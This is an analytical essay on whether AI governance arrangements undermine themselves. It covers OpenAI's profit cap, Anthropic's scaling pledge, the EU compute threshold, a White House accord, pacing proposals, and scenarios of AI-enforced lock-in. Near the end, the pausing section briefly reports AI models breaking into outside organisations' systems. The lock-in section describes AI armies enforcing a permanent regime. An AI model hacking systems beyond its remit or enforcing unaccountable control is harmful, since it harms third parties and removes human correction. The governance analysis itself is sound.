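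This test fails with people who care little about the future. Statistics Estonia publishes how many residents register as Russian, so the Centre Party's leaders can see that number falling, but they have relied more heavily on Russian-speaking voters since 2023. They may doubt that assimilation will change how people vote, and the polls so far give them reason to. But leaders who look no further than the next election would rely on these voters even if they were certain that assimilation would change the vote, just as an impatient elite grants a constitution even though it knows it will lose power as a result.

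Historians' freedom to decide who knew what makes the charge of circularity more serious. Pollock, in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, quotes a reviewer of Greif's book who complained that his many concepts left so little room for tests that prediction became impossible, and that each institution needed an expert's judgement about its own circumstances. Deciding what people knew takes that sort of judgement. If cooperation ends later than a historian's model of foresight predicts, he can say that the parties did not see the end coming, and if it ends earlier, that they did. He can avoid this only by using letters, council minutes or the clauses people wrote to establish what they expected before he works out when the institution should have failed.

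## OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence tried to bind their own future decisions, whereas legislators who put an expiry date on a law leave the next decision to whoever holds power when it expires. OpenAI capped the profits its investors could take in 2019 and removed the cap in October 2025. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and withdrew the promise in February 2026.

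OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's pledge to pause only partly fit Greif and Laitin's definition of an institution, which covers systems that no one can change alone. No single investor, employee or director could rewrite either of them, but Anthropic's leaders could replace their policy by agreeing on a new one. OpenAI's cap was written into contracts with investors, and the nonprofit behind it answered to state officials who supervise charities.

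### A ceiling on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it wanted far more money than donors would give, partly to compete with corporate laboratories such as Google's DeepMind, according to Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit*. It therefore set up a company that could take investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also let only a minority of the board own stakes in the company and barred those members from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

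TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would have to make $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Such a cap would be meaningless for an ordinary company. OpenAI meant it for a future in which it built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the work people do) and earned more than any company before it.

Everyone involved had a reason to accept the cap. The nonprofit got money without giving up control, and staff got something close to ordinary shares. Suppose an early investor saw a 1 per cent chance of getting back 500 times his money, a 10 per cent chance of five times, and otherwise nothing. A cap of 100 times would reduce his average return from 5.5 times his money to 1.5 times, which was still a good bet.

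OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds as it made progress, because later investors would run less risk. Suppose a later investor, paying a much higher price, saw a 20 per cent chance of getting back ten times his money and an 80 per cent chance of losing it all. Without a cap, he would expect to double his money. If his return were capped at four times his investment, he would expect to get back only 80 per cent of it, and would refuse. So capped terms could become less attractive to new investors just as the company needed more of their money.

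### Money with a condition attached

OpenAI's costs rose quickly because training larger models and serving the users of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, took enormous amounts of computing. The table shows how the terms of its funding changed.

| Date | Investment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Capped returns |
| January 2023 | Reportedly $10 billion more from Microsoft | Capped returns |
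| October 2024 | $6.6 billion, valuing OpenAI at $157 billion | Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, valuing OpenAI at $300 billion | SoftBank, the lead investor, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 |

The cap had started to loosen before anyone proposed removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in four years. Microsoft's cap was lower than the first investors'. Fortune reported that year that Microsoft could make at most $92 billion in profit on about $13 billion invested.

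In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted a new structure because it again needed more money than it had imagined, and investors on this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan it then announced, the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it.

### Who objected, and what they saved

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competing company, was already suing it for abandoning its purpose. Meta, another competitor, asked California's attorney general to block the conversion. Both had commercial reasons to obstruct OpenAI. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates made a similar appeal to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The attorneys general mattered more than Musk or Meta because they could go to court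 to keep a charity's assets serving its purpose.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose directors must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. The plan did not restore the cap. That September, OpenAI said the change would let it raise the capital it needed and give the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion.

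OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the negotiations took 18 months and involved both attorneys general, and that investors can now earn unlimited returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, a stake that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 per cent and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. Under conditions the attorneys general obtained, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

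OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap had been parts of one arrangement, but only nonprofit control survived. Investors had made their funding conditional on restructuring. The attorneys general, who had legal power, defended nonprofit control but did not insist on keeping the cap.

The nonprofit both gained and lost. Suppose, as a simplification, that the old caps entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's lifetime profits and the nonprofit to everything after that.

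| Lifetime profits | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these figures, the nonprofit does better under the new structure unless profits pass $1.35 trillion, and it immediately has a valuable asset to sell or borrow against. It does much worse if profits reach the extraordinary levels OpenAI designed the cap for. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation, but they would make up only part of the difference.

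### Whether the cap created the investors who ended it

OpenAI's profit cap arguably undermined itself, first through the money it helped raise. OpenAI could hardly have paid for the models behind ChatGPT without capped investment, and it would not have needed $40 billion if it had not built ChatGPT. The cap also gave people a financial interest in the company's growth. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They were expecting to sell some of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's secrecy. Still, the episode showed that the nonprofit could not easily use its control against the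 people the capped company had attracted.

By 2025 the cap had also begun to matter to the investors already subject to it. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion at the Foundation's valuation, but the reported cap would have limited Microsoft to $105 billion in total, including the return of its investment.

But SoftBank, the investor that pressed hardest, had little connection with the cap. It first invested in the October 2024 round because OpenAI had become valuable, and it would presumably have invested in any company with ChatGPT. OpenAI attracted such investors through its success in raising and using money. The cap contributed only because the nonprofit had been willing to accept money on those terms.

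OpenAI's competition had also changed. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies. Google could fund its research from its own profits, and Anthropic and Musk's xAI could offer investors ordinary shares. OpenAI had contributed to this competition, since former employees founded Anthropic and ChatGPT's popularity pushed Google to hurry. But a company with the same products and no cap would have provoked much the same response.

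Competition with a richer laboratory led OpenAI to adopt the profit cap in 2019, and competition with richer laboratories helped to end it six years later. Over that time, the size of a single funding round grew from $1 billion to $40 billion. This growth looks like a change in a quasi-parameter, but competition had also become much fiercer, so the disturbance was larger the second time.

The cap therefore undermined itself in a limited sense. Investment raised under it funded growth that made it too restrictive, while outside competition determined how soon this mattered and how much bargaining power investors had. The people whom the old rules were going to hurt changed them in advance rather than breaking them, as the established families of Venice had done in 1297.

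### Anthropic's promise

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the central commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

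A promise like this is easy to keep while the next level is far away. Anthropic could keep it by preparing safeguards in time, as it did in May 2025 when it introduced the protections for its third level. It announced no pause while the promise was in force.

The policy also helped Anthropic's reputation. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this the "Race to the Top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did copy the policy by publishing frameworks of their own, and legislators in California and New York drew on the idea.

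OpenAI's framework of April 2025, however, allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the later change by someone at Anthropic, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Each company's caution therefore depended partly on what it expected the others to do.

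### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Outside experts will review some of the reports.

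Anthropic's main stated reason for narrowing its pledge was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or shape the law, and said that only some of these hopes had come true.

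In Anthropic's argument, unlike in a prisoners' dilemma, a company that cares about safety would rather pause than race if its rivals paused too. Suppose it values the outcome at 10 if every developer pauses, 8 if it races while the others pause, 5 if they all race, and 2 if it pauses alone. It would then be willing to pause only if it were at least 60 per cent sure that the others would. If its rivals became so strong that pausing alone achieved nothing, reducing the value of that outcome from 2 to 0, it would need to be about 71 per cent sure.

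By Anthropic's account, it had learnt that rivals would not join a pause, and those rivals had become stronger. Both changes can be explained without self-undermining. Anthropic has an obvious interest in giving this account, since it also stood to lose a great deal of money by pausing, and nothing it has published shows how much that influenced its decision.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance, but thinks the change has made future agreements harder, between laboratories and with governments. In a second post, he describes the new version of the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks Anthropic's experiment in governing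 itself will largely have failed if the company does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone else.

The defender and the critic are partly talking about different things. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, so on paper this was a planned revision. But people still expected Anthropic to pause, and as with the Massachusetts speed limit, their expectations differed from the written rule. If rewriting the policy makes rivals less confident in Anthropic's next promise, they will be less likely to reach the 60 per cent confidence they would need to pause with it.

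### Did the pledge wear itself out?

The best evidence for self-undermining comes from Amodei. He admits that a race to the top works better when the company setting the example is also the leader, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the pledge helped Anthropic recruit, and the recruits helped it lead, then keeping the pledge brought forward the day when a pause might be necessary. It also made a pause more expensive, because a company with more customers loses more by pausing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly criticizes Anthropic for inducing others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

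Nobody has measured how much the pledge contributed to its own decline. Amodei's story about recruits covers responsible practices in general, and people also join AI companies for the pay and the research. OpenAI and Google would have kept improving their models even if Anthropic had never made the pledge. The pledge probably contributed less to its own decline than OpenAI's cap did to its own, since the cap had brought in the money directly.

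The policy also had a design flaw that became visible only as models improved. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that the policy had not produced agreement about how much risk particular models posed, especially in biology. A promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. He adds that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments, argued for the change because he now regards such specific commitments as a mistake. This explanation differs from erosion and outside pressure because the flaw was there from the start.

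Anthropic released version 3.0 on the same day that the US defence secretary gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. Some observers may suspect that this ultimatum prompted the change, but the dispute concerned uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. At least part of the new framework was also ready before the ultimatum, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a goal dated 19 February.

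Anthropic revised its policy more often afterwards. The changelog in the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions published between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. By August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision could mean that the company is learning or that it loosens its rules when they start to constrain it, and the number of versions doesn't show which.

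Anthropic has kept at least some of its newer, softer goals. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards had matched the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty, nearly three months before the target date. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework just before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

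### Pausing without a promise

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, both companies paused some of their training anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios. At the end of that month Anthropic wrote that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

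In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Both companies paused that summer without a pledge obliging them to, but this does not mean the pledge was never necessary. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents that each company had urgent reasons to prevent from recurring. A promise matters most when pausing is against a company's immediate interest, and these pauses do not show what either company would do then.

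Anthropic's next step comes closer to such a case. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, which caused delays that Amodei described as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

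Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, eleven days after the company joined the stock market and raised a record $81 billion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, gives two reasons not to read much into the rise. Funds that follow a share index had to buy the stock that day, and the prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors may already have known about it. The prospectus also warned that safety measures might slow the company relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, so shareholders who object later will have been warned before they bought. OpenAI's investors had instead asked for a change of structure before they would commit their money.

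The same post points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the work is finished. The 2023 promise had the same weakness. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether Anthropic has held back, and a company's word is poor evidence when both sides profit from racing. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they could confirm such dates if their terms let them publish.

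OpenAI has reached much the same position as Anthropic did in February. On the day Amodei announced his delay, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants binding rules on its pace because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public.

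The waiting periods Amodei proposes suggest how much competition limits what a company will do alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model for a law that would bind every leading developer. That is at least four times as long, though the two rules do not cover quite the same models.

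## Would arrangements made during an AI transition lead to their own revision?

OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than three. Some writers on AI worry instead that advanced systems could let whoever holds power at the right moment make an arrangement nearly permanent, so that later generations could not correct its mistakes. Other arguments imply that early arrangements will end quickly, because they depend on temporary conditions, such as rough equality between rivals, that progress in AI removes.

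### How AI could make an arrangement last

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his version, one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep some constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives that AGI control of the army and police, which by then consist largely of AI systems and robots. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all. The enforcing systems may change as they learn, so the original can be reloaded from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling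 up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

A single country could do the same within its borders. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty.

The argument depends on removing the things that have usually brought arrangements to an end.

| Usual source of change | Why MacAskill thinks it could disappear |
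|---|---|
| Leaders die | Digital minds do not age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| Successors have different values | Developers could choose the values of new AI systems, and parents perhaps those of their children |
| People change their minds | People could alter their own minds to fix their beliefs |
| Subjects or soldiers refuse to cooperate | AI soldiers and police would obey, and rulers could create a population that approves of them |
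| New technology upsets the balance of power | Inventors would eventually run out of major discoveries |
| Rivals invade or compete | One power would dominate, or defence would become much easier than attack |

No longer needing people's cooperation matters most here, because Greif and Laitin's theory is about arrangements that people keep up out of self-interest. Genoa's clans needed followers, Bruges needed foreign merchants to come, and emigration weakened the dictator in Bueno de Mesquita's model. A ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were all AI systems could let everyone leave without being weakened.

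Lock-in usually means a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. MacAskill notes that this excludes cases where rulers could change an arrangement but never will. He prefers the definition in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's paper, which says a feature of society is locked in at the moment its long-run form goes from unpredictable to largely predictable. Under this definition, the form of government might keep changing, so an arrangement could be revised many times within limits that somebody set early on.

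Rulers may not need permanent control at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses them to make itself secure for the next twenty, and those to secure forty more. In Greif and Laitin's terms, its rule is self-reinforcing. But for its rule to last, the chance of failure has to keep falling. A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, it would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

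This argument has several weak points. Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI a complicated goal and be sure that it has it. A failed attempt might still produce a permanent arrangement, but not one that anyone had chosen. Reloading the original AGI would show whether its successors had drifted, but the original would be judging situations that its makers had never imagined. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century, but he calls it one of the weakest points of that case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

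MacAskill is not certain either. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be. He says that the US founders may yet prove to have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, if a superintelligent United States builds institutions on them. But their constitution has lasted more than two centuries with an amendment procedure, which Americans have used to abolish slavery and give women the vote, so his example also suits the other side.

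### Agreements between near equals

The opposite case draws on arguments made for other purposes. Rivals accept limits on one another while each can punish the other for cheating, as the Genoese clans did. If AI progress makes one rival much stronger, the weaker one can no longer punish it. An agreement that lets this progress continue would then last longer than the conditions that made it work.

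MacAskill expects that once AI systems improve AI, capability will grow faster the higher it gets, so a small lead could soon become decisive. For example, if one side starts at 1.1 and the other at 1, and each grows continuously at a yearly rate of 20 per cent multiplied by its current level, then after four and a half years the first will be at 110 and the second at 10.

| Years | Stronger side | Weaker side | Ratio |
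|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 4.5 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

If both sides had grown at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. If the weaker side can punish cheating only while the ratio is below 1.5, an agreement between them works for about 3.6 years. This does not make the agreement self-undermining, because the growth might have happened without it. But if the agreement also ended a wasteful rivalry and so raised both growth rates by a quarter, it would work for only about 2.9 years. The agreement would then have brought its own end forward by about nine months, and the rest of the erosion would have outside causes.

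One reply is that defence may become much easier than attack, which in MacAskill's account could keep a balance of power stable even between unequal states. If the weaker side were safe until its rival was ten times as capable, the agreement would work for about 4.5 years. Growth in this example is so fast by then that even such a large advantage in defence adds less than a year.

But growth cannot go on like this forever. If both sides stopped growing at a level of 1,000, the weaker would reach it about five and a half months after the stronger, and they would be equal again. The agreement would depend on what the stronger side did during those months.

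A stronger reply is that the parties to an AI-enforced treaty need to be equal only when they sign it. Once both sides' military systems obey the treaty, the stronger side can't use them to break it. But each side first needs a way to inspect the other's systems and understand their goals. MacAskill thinks future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could make this possible. In the example, those advances would have to come within about three and a half years.

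The main question is therefore whether reliable enforcement arrives while the sides are still equal. If it does not, an early agreement could collapse, and the side that pulled ahead could then impose a permanent one. People who expect early agreements to fail and people who expect a permanent arrangement could both be right.

### A limit based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" to take extra steps: test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They use this number, known as training compute, because developers can estimate it before they train a model, when they can't yet measure its abilities.

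Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that efficiency improves roughly threefold a year for language models. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations, the amount set as the limit, would need about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, or one twenty-seventh as many. A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024 while staying far below the limit. Leading developers also spend far more on training than they used to, so models well behind the best may still exceed it.

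Whether the figure should go up or down depends on its purpose. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To single out the most advanced models, the figure would have to rise as their training runs grew. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear, and to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, the figure would have to fall.

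The rule probably causes very little of this drift. Suppose a training run costs $30 million and the extra duties cost $1 million. A threefold improvement in efficiency saves the developer $20 million whether or not the rule exists, and escaping the duties adds only $1 million to that. If this 5 per cent larger incentive made efficiency improve 5 per cent faster, training a model with the same capability after three years would take 3.1 × 10²³ operations instead of 3.7 × 10²³. Either way, the model would fall far below the limit. In Greif and Laitin's terms, efficiency is close to an ordinary parameter that outside forces change.

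The rule could have more effect on developers whose plans are just above the threshold. One that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the rule by cutting 17 per cent, while one that planned to use 10²⁷ would have to cut 99 per cent. If the rule were changing behaviour, we should see an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ and few just above it. Researchers could check this if developers published their figures, but many do not. The Act closes some loopholes by counting the operations used to produce artificial training data and to fine-tune a model. It does not count the operations a model uses to answer users, although more computation at that stage can also improve its answers.

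The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so they gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to amend it for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk.

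This is planned revision, and it has fewer obstacles than passing a new law. Its weakness is that the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. Companies just above the threshold have a strong reason to ask for a higher one, while the people a lower threshold would protect are scattered and may never know that a particular model was not covered. The Act also requires a general evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. If efficiency tripled each year, it would increase 81-fold between evaluations, so the Commission would have to act well before each one was due.

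A change of government can also end such a rule before efficiency gains make it obsolete. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator examines both the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

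Trump called the accord "morally binding" and almost like a constitution, but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Companies have reasons of their own to stop their models breaking into other people's computers. They may also comply with the accord to avoid stricter rules. Stricter rules were a believable threat in 2026, because export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and the summer's hacking incidents had made AI safety a political issue.

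Suppose complying with the accord costs a company 3 units a year and a strict law would cost it 20. Soon after the incidents, the company thinks a law has a 40 per cent chance of passing if it ignores the accord and a 20 per cent chance if it complies. Complying then saves it an expected 4 units, more than the 3 it costs. After several quiet years, the chances might be 12 per cent and 6 per cent. Complying would then save only 1.2 units, and the company would do better to cut back on compliance.

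If the accord's controls had caused the quiet, the accord would be undermining itself in the strict sense, because its success would have removed the fear that made companies comply. A new incident would restore the fear, so compliance might rise and fall with the news. Each company might also rely on the others to comply, because a law would apply to all of them and one company's good conduct does little to prevent it.

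The accord could also strengthen itself. The auditors will have paying clients, and the internal teams will have jobs and budgets to defend, much as Union veterans came to defend their pensions. If audit reports helped companies win customers or get cheaper insurance, complying would be profitable even without the threat of a law. A few months is too short to tell which effect is stronger.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that governments might eventually incorporate into "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). So the people who would have to bring about a revision disagreed from the beginning about whether the accord needed one.

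In December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026. Each is to have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027, and will aim for its board committee to have met by then to review its compliance.

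These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the committees will check whether companies follow the accord, not whether it still suits the models they are building. A company could pass every review while its models developed abilities that nobody had thought of in 2026. The regular meetings on standards are the natural place to deal with this, but the accord doesn't oblige the companies to publish what they discuss there or to change anything.

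### Slowing down while staying ahead

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

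*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further that September and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

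That condition is the plan's weak point. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a pacing rule slows them to two thirds of their previous speed while the Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by four months a year. If American politicians will accept the rule only while the lead is at least six months, it lasts eighteen months. In that time the American companies make twelve months' worth of progress, so the rule delays them by six months. Each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so a full year's delay on the same terms would require a starting lead of eighteen months.

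The slowdown is a much clearer case of self-undermining than the training limit, because it uses up the lead that makes it acceptable. This effect is also easy to foresee, so a government that wants to stay ahead may refuse to begin, like the informed players in the eroding game. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also observes that pacing looks acceptable because two American companies dominate the frontier and China is far behind, and a slowdown would weaken both conditions.

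The lead would shrink less if the Chinese companies slowed down as well. They may do so unintentionally, since companies that copy the leaders have less to copy when the leaders slow down. Amodei also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips and to stop its companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. If such measures also slowed the Chinese companies to two thirds of their speed, the lead would stay at twelve months and the rule could continue.

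But these measures may harm the last step of the plan. China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A government that believes this has little reason to join a slowdown. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion essay in The New Indian Express, makes a similar criticism. It uses a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The model's results depend on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists.

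The essay places Amodei's plan in one of the situations the researchers describe, where the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the essay, this situation ends in the model when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. If so, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more for the agreement than export controls would. The agreement would also be self-reinforcing for a time, since each frightening result evaluators shared would give both sides more reason to keep going slowly. The essay is right that Amodei says much more about chips than about sharing evidence, but chip controls could still allow time for fear to grow.

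In another situation in the model, both countries would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the name of a different game for the companies' situation. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, proof that rivals have stopped doesn't help, because each company does better by racing whatever the others do. If each would rather pause as long as the others do, such proof may be enough. Outside evaluators could provide it, and each confirmed pause could make the next one easier.

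However, evaluators inside American companies cannot inspect Chinese ones. The same essay notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre training a more powerful model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A limit on the speed of AI research would need a measure of that speed that both governments trust, and nobody has built one yet.

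### When nothing better is ready

Even if an arrangement will wear itself out, people may not replace it with a better one. Greif concludes in *Institutions, History, and Development*, the last chapter of his 2006 book, that an institution can undermine itself even when no better alternative exists, and gives the community responsibility system as his example. An institution may also survive after it has stopped being useful, as a limit on AI training might if companies found it easy to satisfy and regulators had other things to do.

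A failed pacing agreement would leave the companies in a different position from where they started. In the example, they return to full speed after eighteen months with their lead cut from twelve months to six. They have gained six months for safety work but would have less room to slow down again if a dangerous model appeared. Whether the agreement was worth making depends on how well they used that time.

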